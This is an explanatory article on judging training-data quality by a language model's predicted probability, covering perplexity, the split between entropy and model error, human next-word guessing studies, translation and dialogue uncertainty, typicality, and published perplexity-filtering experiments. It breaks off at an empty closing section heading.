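# Using a language model's own predicted probability to judge the quality of training data

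## What a model's probability for a text measures

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train such models mostly on text from the web, and much of it is poor, including spam, garbled pages, bad translations and unsupported claims. There is too much for people to read, so developers want an automatic quality score. One that is easy to compute is the probability a language model gives to the words in the text. Developers then drop the improbable parts or give them less weight in training. This practice assumes that improbable text tends to be bad, and judging that assumption requires knowing what goes into the probability.

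### From tokens to perplexity

A language model predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and computes a probability for each of them at every position in a text. The target token is the one that actually comes next. Its loss, also called surprisal, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a half gives 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, derive this formula from the more general cross-entropy, which is a sum over the whole vocabulary. The correct answer has weight 1 at the target token and 0 everywhere else, so all the other terms drop out. The loss therefore doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other tokens.

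*Using a GPT2 transformer model to get word predictability*, the guide to the pangoling software package for extracting word predictability scores, runs the smallest GPT-2 on the proverb "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" as an example. The first "The" has no score because nothing comes before it.

| Target token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.00002 | 10.9 |
| doesn | 0.004 | 5.50 |
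| 't | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| fall | 0.027 | 3.60 |
| far | 0.054 | 2.91 |
| from | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| the | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| tree | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| . | 0.27 | 1.30 |

Perplexity reduces such a column to one number for the text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the usual definition, the exponential of the average loss per token. Here the nine losses average 2.83, so the perplexity is about 17. A model choosing among 17 equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. Perplexities from two models that split text into tokens differently are hard to compare, as Jurafsky and Martin warn, because the average is per token.

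"Apple" contributes 43 per cent of the total loss, and without it the perplexity of the other eight tokens would be about 6. GPT-2 gave the word a probability of roughly 1 in 54,000, slightly lower than the chance of picking it at random from the vocabulary. "Apple" is the right word in a correct sentence, but its probability is low because thousands of words can follow "The" when there is no other context.

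Entropy puts a number on that openness. It is the loss to expect if the next token were a random draw from a given distribution $q$:

$$H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$$

The entropy of a model's prediction is high when many tokens are about equally likely. An open context is a point in a text where many different continuations are valid. After "far from the", GPT-2 gives "tree" a probability of 76 per cent and the next most likely token, "trees", less than 3 per cent, so the entropy of its prediction there is low.

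Developers score data this way at two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, and developers usually score each document beforehand to decide whether to include it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the pretrained model further on example answers to instructions, using the same loss. They may score whole answers before SFT or single tokens during it. The scoring model, whose probabilities supply the score, may be the model being trained or a separate one.

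### Unpredictable text and model error

Suppose that people who have written a given context go on to the next token according to some distribution $q$, and that the model predicts a distribution $p$. The average loss over everything they might write is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log p(y)] = -\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$ splits this in two:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y) + \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

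$H(q)$ is the entropy of the text itself. It depends only on how people write, and no model can achieve a lower average loss. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting $p$ when the true distribution is $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the context "The food was" as an example. In an illustration with invented figures, writers continue it with "delicious" half the time and with "expensive" and "bland" a quarter of the time each. The entropy is then 1.04 nats. A model that swaps the frequencies of "delicious" and "bland" has an average loss of 1.21, and the difference, 0.17, is its error. Even a perfect model would have an average loss of 1.04 per token here, on text with nothing wrong in it.

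In trained models the entropy term is by far the larger of the two on average. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, read the split off a scaling law, an empirical formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. For the Chinchilla models of 2022 it runs

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant stands for the entropy of text and the shrinking terms for model error. With 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, those terms come to 0.07 and 0.18, so about 86 per cent of the average loss is entropy. That is a share of the average. It does not settle how much of the *difference* between two documents' scores comes from entropy, and a filter works on differences.

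The constant is also hard to estimate because nobody observes $q$. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest average loss among its models as an upper bound on the entropy, about 0.71 bits per byte of text, or 0.49 in natural-log units. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) use a floor of 0.32 natural-log units per byte for web text from August 2026, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.33. They call the uncertainty about this floor the most important limitation of their results.

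Unpredictability in the thing itself is called aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Which kind applies depends on what the observer knows. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as random until someone knows the full physical state of the coin. Similarly, a telephone number on a web page is a string of random digits to anyone who doesn't have the directory.

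Treating the second term as missing knowledge also assumes, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues state, that the model is calibrated, meaning that tokens to which it gives a 70 per cent probability follow in 70 per cent of cases. The term is then exactly the information about the next token that the context carries and the model fails to use. If the model is not calibrated, the term also includes error from misjudging the odds. Calibration alone guarantees little, though, because a model that ignored the context and always predicted the overall frequencies of words would be perfectly calibrated.

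Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately is harder still. The identity is exact, but no existing method cleanly separates its terms. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which estimators of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs, supposedly a sign of epistemic uncertainty, about as well as epistemic estimators did. The epistemic estimators also predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as the aleatoric ones.

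### Three causes of a low probability

The identity describes an average over everything writers might have written. Someone scoring data sees only one token at each position, and that token can have a low probability for three different reasons.

**Some text has a low probability because it is wrong.** This noise includes misprints, mistranslations, scrambled words and unsupported claims. If a web page misquoted the proverb as "The apple doesn't fall far from the table", the last word would have a loss of 4.50 under GPT-2, compared with 0.28 for "tree".

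**Many continuations were valid.** Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, give the example of the prompt "Vänern is", which could continue naturally in many ways. Each continuation gets a small share of the probability, including the one the author chose. This happens even with trivial words. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) lists the most frequent low-probability tokens in models' written-out reasoning, and they include "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which could replace one another without changing the argument.

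**The model lacks the knowledge.** If that prompt is extended to "Vänern is the largest lake in", the only correct next word is "Sweden". A model that has not learned this spreads its probability over several countries, so the correct answer gets a high loss. An untrained model spreads its probability widely at every word. The pangoling guide also runs a tiny test model on the apple proverb. That model's most probable word after "far from the" is "stairs", with a loss of 10.7. "Tree" is not among its top ten, so the correct word has a loss of at least 10.7, whereas the ordinary GPT-2 gives it 0.28 in the same sentence.

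GPT-2 assigns a loss of 4.50 to the misquotation "table", but 5.50 to "doesn" and 10.9 to "apple", which are both correct. Any cut-off strict enough to remove the wrong word would also remove the two correct ones. Part of the loss on "apple" may be GPT-2's own error, since it is a weak model predicting from only one word, but the loss alone doesn't show how much.

The causes can also produce exactly the same loss. Let the target token have a probability of 0.05, and so a loss of 3.0, in each of these invented contexts:

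| Context | What writers do | What the model predicts | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | choose evenly among 20 words | the same 20 words, evenly | entropy 3.0, model error 0 |
| Unlearned fact | always write one word | 20 candidates, evenly | entropy 0, model error 3.0 |
| Misprint | almost always write one word | that word at 0.95, the misprint at 0.05 | the text |

The model's entire prediction is the same for the open context and the unlearned fact, so even a score that used all of it could not separate them. The misprint can be told apart from these two because the model puts nearly all its probability on another word. But a model that has firmly absorbed a common falsehood does the same when given a sentence that states the truth.

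*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the ambiguity with a coin. A calibrated model may predict heads at 50 per cent because the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. The loss is 0.69 on every toss in both cases. For the fair coin, all of this loss is entropy, but if the biased coins land on their favoured side nine times in ten, more than half of it is model error. Arora and Goyal give a similar example from language, the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers are certain who "they" are, so if a model is split evenly between councilmen and demonstrators, its loss of 0.69 is all model error.

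Both papers conclude that the loss alone does not show how much of it comes from the entropy of the text and how much from the model's error. Arora and Goyal say that measuring the entropy part for a given word requires asking humans. Johnson and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the truth, a dataset with one answer per question does not generally show how close a model is to it. Their remedy is to collect two independent answers to each question, which ordinary web text does not provide because a page normally contains only one continuation of each context.

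### The inference and the objection to it

Filters nevertheless assume that a text is probably bad if the model gives it a low probability. *SynthCoder* (2025), on training models to complete program code, filters fine-tuning data this way. It discards the 5 per cent of examples with the highest perplexity, on the grounds that errors are more common among them. It also discards the lowest 5 per cent, which the model has supposedly learned already. *BhashaKritika* (2025) also uses high perplexity as a sign of bad text, in pretraining documents in Indian languages. It sets the cut-off for each language at the 80th percentile of perplexity in a sample of clean, high-quality text, so a fifth of that sample is above the cut-off. After inspecting the results, its developers raised the cut-off for languages where the filter was flagging good text.

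There is a sensible case for treating low probability as a sign of poor quality. Misspelt and scrambled text breaks the regularities that a model learns from other text, so it should get a low probability. Training on such text also does disproportionate harm. The gradient, which sets the size and direction of each training update, is $-\nabla p / p$ for a target token with probability $p$. A small $p$ makes the update large, and if the token is an error, the update moves the model towards the error.

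Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) raise nearly the same objection in *Error Norm Truncation*, a paper on training with noisy data. They call it intuitive to infer bad data from low probability, but note that "a low prediction probability can also indicate a high entropy context". In their example, the target word "house" has a low probability because the model assigns most of the probability to "building", "hotel" and "mansion". They add that the probability can also be low because the model has not trained for long enough, and warn that removing or down-weighting tokens in either situation could harm training.

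The inference is only probabilistic, so it can survive these objections, but whether it holds depends on what proportion of the tokens are wrong. Suppose that 1 token in 100 is wrong, and that a cut-off removes 90 per cent of the wrong tokens and 10 per cent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 tokens, it removes 90 wrong ones and 990 good ones, so only about 8 per cent of the removed tokens were wrong. If half of all the tokens were wrong, 90 per cent of those removed would be wrong.

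## Why good text often has a low probability

The number of good tokens a likelihood filter removes depends on how often good text is improbable. Researchers have measured this by asking people to guess what comes next in published prose, and by collecting many translations of one sentence or many replies to one remark.

### How well people guess the next word

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, revealing the correct letter after each wrong guess. The person guessed 89 of the 129 letters and spaces correctly, or 69 per cent. Most of the mistakes came at the start of a new word or syllable, because the text can continue in more ways there.

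In a second version, the person kept guessing until the letter was right. The passage began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The person got 79 of its 102 letters and spaces on the first attempt, but eight took more than five attempts. The first "r" of "reverse" took 15 and the "v" took 17, but the next three letters took one each. From a larger set of guesses, Shannon estimated the entropy at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who has seen the previous 100 letters. At Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per word, plus a space, this is like choosing among 10 to 140 equally likely words each time. The estimate rests on only 100 guesses, and Shannon warned of considerable sampling error.

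Psychologists later ran the experiment with whole words and many more people. In *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, Luke and Christianson (2016) took 55 short passages from news articles, popular science magazines and fiction. They showed people the opening of a passage, asked them to guess the next word, then revealed that word and asked for the one after it. They collected about 40 guesses for each word from a total of 470 people, and the dataset is now known as the Provo Corpus. The results differ between content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and function words such as prepositions and pronouns.

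| | Content words | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of people who guessed the actual word | 13% | 30% |
| Actual word was the most common guess | 21% | 40% |
| More than two-thirds of people guessed the actual word | 5% | 19% |

A filter that deleted every word that differed from people's most common guess would remove 79 per cent of the content words and 60 per cent of the function words from these passages, which are ordinary published prose. The loss would be greatest for adjectives, at 91 per cent.

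When people guessed the next word wrong, they were often close. *The Provo Corpus* (Luke and Christianson, 2017) gives the example of a passage that begins "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still". Only 7 per cent of people guessed the next word, "blocked", but 79 per cent guessed a verb, and the two most common guesses were "closed" and "covered". People could tell roughly what the writer was about to say, but not which of several suitable words the writer had picked.

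The same word can also be easy to guess in one sentence and nearly impossible in another. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) reuses a set of 216 sentence triplets, each with three different contexts leading up to the same word. In one triplet, "glasses" follows both "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear" and "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". Across the set, about 91 per cent of people guessed the word in the most helpful context and about 1 per cent in the least helpful. If those shares were a model's probabilities, the loss on the word would rise from 0.09 to 4.6, even though the less predictable sentences have nothing wrong with them.

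Human guesses can't measure low probabilities precisely, though. With 40 to 90 people guessing each word, often nobody guesses the actual word, so a probability of 1 in 200 can't be distinguished from one of 1 in 20,000. Language models can make that distinction, and it helps predict how people read. Nair and Oh used both GPT-2's surprisal and surprisal computed from human guesses to predict how long people spend reading each word. On four of six measures, adding GPT-2's surprisal improved on predictions from the guesses, while adding the guesses didn't improve on predictions from GPT-2. Part of GPT-2's advantage came from its finer resolution. A low model probability is therefore a reasonable sign that a word will slow readers down, but it doesn't mean the word is wrong.

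### Open contexts in models' predictions

A filter uses a model's probabilities, so it also matters whether they reflect that a context is open, and there is good evidence that they do. If a model divides its probability evenly among $k$ tokens, the entropy of its prediction is $\ln k$, which is 0.69 for two tokens and 1.10 for three. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *HE-SNR* that entropies cluster around these values.

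Wang, Fu and colleagues used two models from the Chinese company Meituan, with 68 billion and 560 billion parameters. The text came from 500 records of AI agents successfully fixing bugs in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. At each position, they took the model's ten most probable tokens, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 and computed the entropy. When the target token was the most probable one, the entropy was usually close to 0. When it was not, the distribution of entropies had peaks at $\ln 2$ and $\ln 3$. For the output of software tools, which contains line numbers and random IDs, there was a peak at $\ln 10$, because any of the ten digits could come next. They also found the peaks at $\ln 2$ and $\ln 3$ in models from other companies and on 5,000 mathematics questions.

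An entropy of $\ln 2$ doesn't prove that a model is choosing between two equal candidates. One strong favourite and a long tail of weak alternatives can have the same entropy. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, a paper that proposes a fine-tuning method, deal with this by counting the candidates in two ways:

$$N_1 = e^{H(p)}, \qquad N_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

$N_2$ gives more weight to the most probable tokens, and the two counts are equal only when all the candidates are equally likely. In three models from the Qwen and Llama families, predictions whose two counts were nearly equal clustered at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 candidates. In one worked solution, after "we multiply both sides", the model assigned "of" and "by" 50 per cent each. In another, after "Now,", it assigned "divide", "let" and "we" a third each.

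If a model considers two words equally likely and rules out all others, the target token has a loss of 0.69 whichever word the author used. A random digit has a loss of 2.30, so a ten-digit reference number adds 23 to the total loss of a text even if every digit is correct.

But models do not spread their probability over the same words as people. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, compared models with the Provo guesses using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. When they split the human guesses for each context into two groups, the distance between the groups was 0.42 on average. The distance from the human guesses was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for the much larger BLOOM and 0.76 for the ChatGPT of the time.

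GPT-2 did well where the context nearly determined the next word and badly where people disagreed. Some of the poor results are unavoidable, since two small samples from an open context will share few words even if they come from the same population. Still, a model's entropy may be an unreliable way to recognise open contexts, because it describes the model's own candidates, which in those contexts may differ a good deal from what people would write.

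Ilia and Aziz suspected that the mismatch arises because training text normally contains only one continuation of each context. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on all the human guesses for each context. On passages held back from training, the model's distance from the human guesses fell from 0.81 to 0.50, compared with 0.44 between two groups of people. Fine-tuning on the original passages, with one continuation each, left the distance at 0.81. However, the model trained on many guesses became worse at factual questions with one right answer.

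### Many correct translations and many possible replies

Translation is useful for studying valid alternatives because every translator starts from the same sentence. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Intrinsic uncertainty is part of the task itself, since most sentences have several correct translations. Extrinsic uncertainty comes from noise in the training data, such as partial translations and source sentences left untranslated on the target side.

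The paper's clearest case of intrinsic uncertainty is a stage direction from the proceedings of the European Parliament, "The President cut off the speaker". It occurs almost 800 times in the paper's English–French training data, with 36 different French translations. The model's probabilities for these translations closely matched their frequencies in the data, so a correct but uncommon translation got a low probability.

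Ten translators also wrote new French versions of 500 test sentences. BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its words and phrases overlap with those of a reference translation. The same model output scored 41.6 against the usual single reference and 81.5 against the ten new ones. Much of its apparent error therefore came from comparing it with only one of many good translations.

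The model also gave human translations much lower probabilities than the translations it produced by beam search, a method that keeps only the few most probable partial outputs at each step. In a blind comparison of the English–French translations, three professional translators preferred the model's version in 46 per cent of cases and the human one in 42 per cent, so the two were about equally good. Anyone who used the model's probabilities to choose between the two sets would have rejected the human translations without any gain in quality.

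That gap comes partly from real variety among translators and partly from model error. Two human translations of the same sentence overlapped with an average BLEU of 44.5, but two random samples from the model reached only 28.6. The model spread its probability more widely than people do, which left too little for many of the good translations.

Extrinsic uncertainty had a different effect. In 1.1 to 2.0 per cent of the training pairs, the translation was mostly a copy of the source sentence. To test how much this matters, Ott and colleagues took English–German data without copies, replaced a chosen share of the translations with copies, and trained models on the result. Replacing 1 per cent lowered BLEU by 3.3 points when beam search kept 20 candidates. Replacing 10 per cent cut BLEU by more than half in every setting that kept more than one candidate.

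Small amounts of copying did so much harm because the tokens in a copy are, on average, very probable. The first token is unlikely, with a probability about equal to the rate of copying in the training data, but after three tokens or so, the rest of the copy is almost certain. If the first token has a probability of 2 per cent (a loss of 3.9) and each of the next 29 has a loss of 0.05, the average loss is 0.18. The English–French model's average loss on ordinary held-out translations was 0.94. Beam search with many candidates keeps the unlikely first token long enough to find the very probable tokens that follow. A likelihood filter that used the same model would rate the copy as excellent data.

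A model trained on cleaner text can score data better. Ott and colleagues trained one on news commentary, which contained no copies of source sentences passed off as translations, and used it to discard the lowest-scoring pairs from a larger corpus, leaving about 4 million of 5.9 million. A translation model trained on the remaining pairs lost much less quality when beam search kept many candidates, and adding a rule against outputs that copied the source brought the total gain to 0.5 BLEU. The experiment therefore also supports scoring data with a model, if that model has not learned the noise.

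Conversation is even more open than translation, since two good replies to the same remark can mean different things. In *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, Csáky, Purgai and Recski (2019) used this openness to filter training dialogues. They computed the entropy of the replies that followed each remark in the dataset, and of the remarks that preceded each reply, then removed pairs where one or both were high. The remarks with the highest entropy were generic ones such as "yes", "thank you" and "why?", which many different replies can follow. Chatbots trained on the remaining dialogues gave more varied replies and did better overall on 17 automatic metrics.

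This filter removed dialogues that had nothing wrong with them. The result suggests that some open examples are poor training material even when they are correct, because a chatbot trained on too many of them learns to give bland answers. But it doesn't support removing improbable replies. Generic replies such as "Yes" are probable after many remarks, so a likelihood filter would tend to keep the replies that Csáky and colleagues wanted to remove.

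Perplexity can also be useless for comparing answers when a question is too open-ended. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models that judge which of two answers is better prefer English answers because they prefer text with low perplexity. This required measuring the perplexity of answers to multiple-choice questions with the choices hidden. Given only a question like "Which of the following is true?", a model is more likely to ask for the choices than to produce the exact statement in the answer key. The correct answer then has a very high perplexity that doesn't reflect its quality. The researchers used GPT-5 to identify such questions and removed them.

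Even when a question has a fixed answer, a correct response can have a high perplexity simply because the model would have phrased it differently. Zhou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the style of the model that was scoring them, and measured perplexity only on the words that gave the answer. They acknowledge that style still had some effect. Filters for training data usually don't rewrite the text or limit the measurement to the words that matter.

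### Why the most probable text is not the best

Human translations had lower probabilities than machine translations of equal quality, and untranslated copies had higher probabilities than both. A biased coin shows how this can happen even when the model is perfect. Suppose a coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing on heads and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss, but that sequence almost never occurs.

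| Tails in 100 tosses | Probability of each such sequence | Number of such sequences | Chance of getting one of them | Average loss per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.003% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 13% | 0.33 |
| 20 | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 0.54 |

All heads is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 10 tails, but there are 17 trillion sequences with 10 tails. About 94 per cent of the time, the number of tails is between 5 and 15, which puts the average loss per toss between 0.22 and 0.44, around the coin's entropy of 0.33. As the number of tosses grows, the average loss approaches the entropy. Information theorists call the sequences with an average loss near the entropy the typical set. It contains nearly every sequence the coin produces but excludes all heads, the most probable sequence.

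Some recordings of this coin might come from a faulty machine that writes "heads" whatever happens. The real coin produces 100 heads in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts, but the faulty machine records them every time. A filter that scores recordings by their probability would give the faulty ones its highest score.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) gave a large version of GPT-2 the openings of web pages and compared its continuations with the ones people had written. The human text had a perplexity of 12.4. Beam search, which looks for highly probable text, produced continuations with a perplexity of 1.5, and 29 per cent of them ended up repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes the next one more probable.

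At the opposite extreme, text drawn at random from GPT-2's full distribution had a perplexity of 22.7 and was often incoherent. When Holtzman and colleagues excluded the least probable tokens at each step and drew at random from the rest, the text was much better and had a perplexity of 13.1, close to the human figure. This partly supports the idea that very improbable text is bad, but the best text in this experiment had a middling probability.

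In *On the Probability–Quality Paradox in Language Generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) use typicality to explain why good text often has a low probability. They propose that the total loss of a human-like text should be close to the entropy of natural language, and that text with a much higher or lower loss should be worse. They tested this against people's quality ratings of human and machine text from several tasks. Good text had a loss closer to the entropy than expected by chance, though they describe the evidence as preliminary.

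The argument applies to averages over long texts, not directly to single tokens. A single toss of the coin has a loss of either 0.11 or 2.30, never the average of 0.33, and the most probable result, heads, is also the usual one. A very high probability for one token is therefore no cause for suspicion, and good text contains many such tokens. High probability becomes suspicious when it continues through a whole document, as in a repeated phrase or an untranslated copy.

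Unlike a coin, text also has no single entropy. Shannon reported that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry were generally harder to guess than ordinary literary prose. A perplexity that is normal for a scientific article could therefore be high for a novel, and a single upper cut-off for both would remove more of the science. Typicality is another reason to discard the examples with the lowest perplexity, as SynthCoder does, since some of them may be repetitive.

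## Filtering whole documents by perplexity

A perplexity filter for pretraining data scores each document, ranks the documents by score and discards part of the ranking before training begins. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues at Facebook described a version that later filters build on in *CCNet* (2019). They wanted clean text in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After removing duplicated paragraphs and identifying the language of each page, they had 1.5 billion documents in 174 languages from a single month's crawl.

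### From scoring model to cut-off

A developer starts by choosing a scoring model and the text to train it on. Wenzek and colleagues trained a separate 5-gram model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. A 5-gram model predicts a token from the four before it, using counts of how often short sequences occur. These models predict text much less accurately than neural networks, but they are fast enough to score billions of pages.

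What a perplexity score measures depends on the text used to train the scoring model. A model trained on Wikipedia assigns low perplexity to pages that resemble Wikipedia. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) instead trained the scoring model on a random sample of the corpus they wanted to filter. They point out that perplexity then measures a text's difficulty more than its similarity to a chosen standard.

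In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how much the scoring model matters. They scored 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl with models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters, then trained new models on different parts of each ranking and measured the new models' perplexity on held-out web text. The best perplexity was 2.2 per cent lower with the largest scoring model than with the smallest. The larger scoring models had also learned from far more text, so size alone may not explain the gain. Among the small scoring models, one trained on Wikipedia led to a perplexity 0.69 per cent lower than one trained on Common Crawl. A scoring model that had seen 55 per cent of its training data ranked text about as well as a fully trained one, but 14 per cent was too little.

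The scoring model then computes the average loss per token of each document. In a long document, this average depends little on any single open context. "Apple" contributed 43 per cent of the total loss in the nine-token proverb, but it would contribute only 0.4 per cent in a 900-token document with the same average loss. Chance variation in an average also shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. The nine losses in the proverb have a standard deviation of about 3.3. If a document's losses varied that much and were independent, chance would typically move the average by 1.1 over nine tokens and by 0.11 over 900.

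Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token, so a single error barely changes it. If one wrong token in a 900-token document has a loss of 10, and the right token would have had a loss of 1, the error raises the average by 0.01. A document filter can therefore detect text that is bad throughout, such as a garbled page, but not one false sentence in an otherwise normal article.

Averaging also leaves untouched any difference that runs through a whole document. For a long document from a genre $g$, the average loss settles near

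$$\bar{H}_g + \overline{\mathrm{KL}}_g$$

where $\bar{H}_g$ is the average entropy of the contexts in that genre and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_g$ is the scoring model's average error on them. Neither term shrinks as the document gets longer. If one genre has an entropy 0.5 higher than another, its perplexity will be about 65 per cent higher, however long the documents are. The error term has the same effect on a dialect or topic that was rare in the scoring model's training text.

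Perplexity also varies between languages, so developers set a separate cut-off for each. Wenzek and colleagues found that perplexities were tightly bunched in some languages and widely spread in others. They suspected that the cause was the size of the Wikipedia used to train each model, rather than the quality of the web pages. Their English model was trained on about 45 times as much text as their Gujarati one. They therefore divided each language's documents into three equal parts, the head (lowest perplexity), middle and tail. This removes the bias between languages, but discarding every tail treats the same share of each language as poor.

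### Which part of the ranking to keep

There is evidence for keeping the documents with the lowest perplexity. Wenzek and colleagues trained word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, on each third of the perplexity ranking and tested them on analogy questions. In English, the vectors scored 77.9 per cent when trained on the lowest-perplexity third, 74.2 on the middle third and 62.0 on the highest-perplexity third. In Polish, the scores were 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9.

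*DataComp-LM* (2024) is a benchmark in which researchers train the same language model on differently filtered web text and compare the results. Its perplexity filter scored documents with a 154-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and kept those with low perplexity. The main measure was accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

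| Filter added to rule-based cleaning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| A language model judges whether each document is helpful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Trained classifier (fastText) | 30.2 |

Perplexity filtering achieved a little over half of the classifier's gain. The classifier, a small model that looks at a document's words and phrases, had learned to distinguish answers to instructions and popular Reddit explanations from ordinary web pages. In a test with larger models, filtering with this classifier led to a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for a classifier that used Wikipedia as its example of good text. Resemblance to Wikipedia, which CCNet's perplexity measures, may therefore be a poor target for either kind of filter. *DataComp-LM* also notes that it could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between training runs, so gaps of a few tenths of a point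 mean little.

Marion and colleagues found instead that keeping the middle of the perplexity ranking worked best and keeping the lowest-perplexity documents worked worst. They compared the lowest, middle and highest parts of the ranking, keeping between 10 and 70 per cent of the data each time. With scores from the 52-billion-parameter model, training on the middle half lowered the new model's perplexity by 0.97 per cent compared with training on everything, and the middle 30 per cent did almost as well.

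That gain is small, equal to about 0.01 in average loss. Filtering also didn't shorten training, because the new models trained for the same number of steps and saw the remaining text more often. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 1.5 per cent, but some randomly reduced datasets also beat the full one. The clearer finding is that selecting by perplexity worked better than random selection at every dataset size. It also worked better than selecting by the average error norm (the distance between the predicted distribution and the correct answer), which did about as well as random selection.

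Ankner and colleagues found that the best part to keep depends on the corpus. They scored documents from the Pile and Dolma with a 125-million-parameter model, trained models on the selected halves, and averaged each model's accuracy over 33 tasks, again scaled so that random guessing scores 0. The Pile combines 22 sources, including books, code, scientific papers and legal text, and only 16 per cent of it comes from general web pages. Dolma is 81 per cent Common Crawl. Keeping the half with the highest perplexity worked best on the Pile, while keeping the middle half worked best on Dolma.

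| Corpus and model size | No filter | Best half by perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1 billion parameters | 13.7 | 15.6 |
| Pile, 3 billion | 18.6 | 20.7 |
| Dolma, 1 billion | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Dolma, 3 billion | 19.2 | 19.8 |

This is good evidence that a small model's perplexity is useful for choosing training data for a model more than 20 times larger. On the Pile, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data also reached the unfiltered model's final accuracy in 1.45 times fewer steps. But discarding the *most* probable half of the Pile improved the model, which is evidence against the simple rule that improbable text is bad.

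| | Scoring model's training text | Text filtered | Best part to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzek and colleagues | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | lowest perplexity |
| *DataComp-LM* | Wikipedia, books, scientific papers | cleaned Common Crawl | lowest (the only part tested) |
| Marion and colleagues | large web datasets | cleaned Common Crawl | middle |
| Ankner and colleagues | sample of the Pile | the Pile | highest |
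| Ankner and colleagues | sample of Dolma | Dolma | middle |

The scoring model's training text explains part of the disagreement. Low perplexity means that a document resembles good writing if the model was trained on selected good writing, but that the document is typical or formulaic if the model was trained on the corpus itself. A new model may learn little from more documents of the second kind. The choice of training text can't explain all of the disagreement, because Marion and colleagues got their best result from the middle of the perplexity range even with a scoring model trained on Wikipedia. The typical-set argument is another reason to favour the middle, since it implies that good text has neither a very high nor a very low average loss.

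The teams also judged success differently. Marion and colleagues used perplexity on ordinary web text, but Ankner and colleagues showed that this measure can mislead. Training on their filtered half of the Pile raised the 1-billion-parameter model's perplexity on held-out text from the full Pile, from 7.83 to 8.51, even though the model answered more questions correctly.

Ankner and colleagues offer no theory that predicts which part of a new corpus to keep, but they report that the choice that worked best for 1-billion-parameter models also worked for 3-billion-parameter ones. A developer can therefore train several small models on different parts of the ranking, compare them on the tasks that matter, and train a larger model on the part that worked best.

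### What the filters remove

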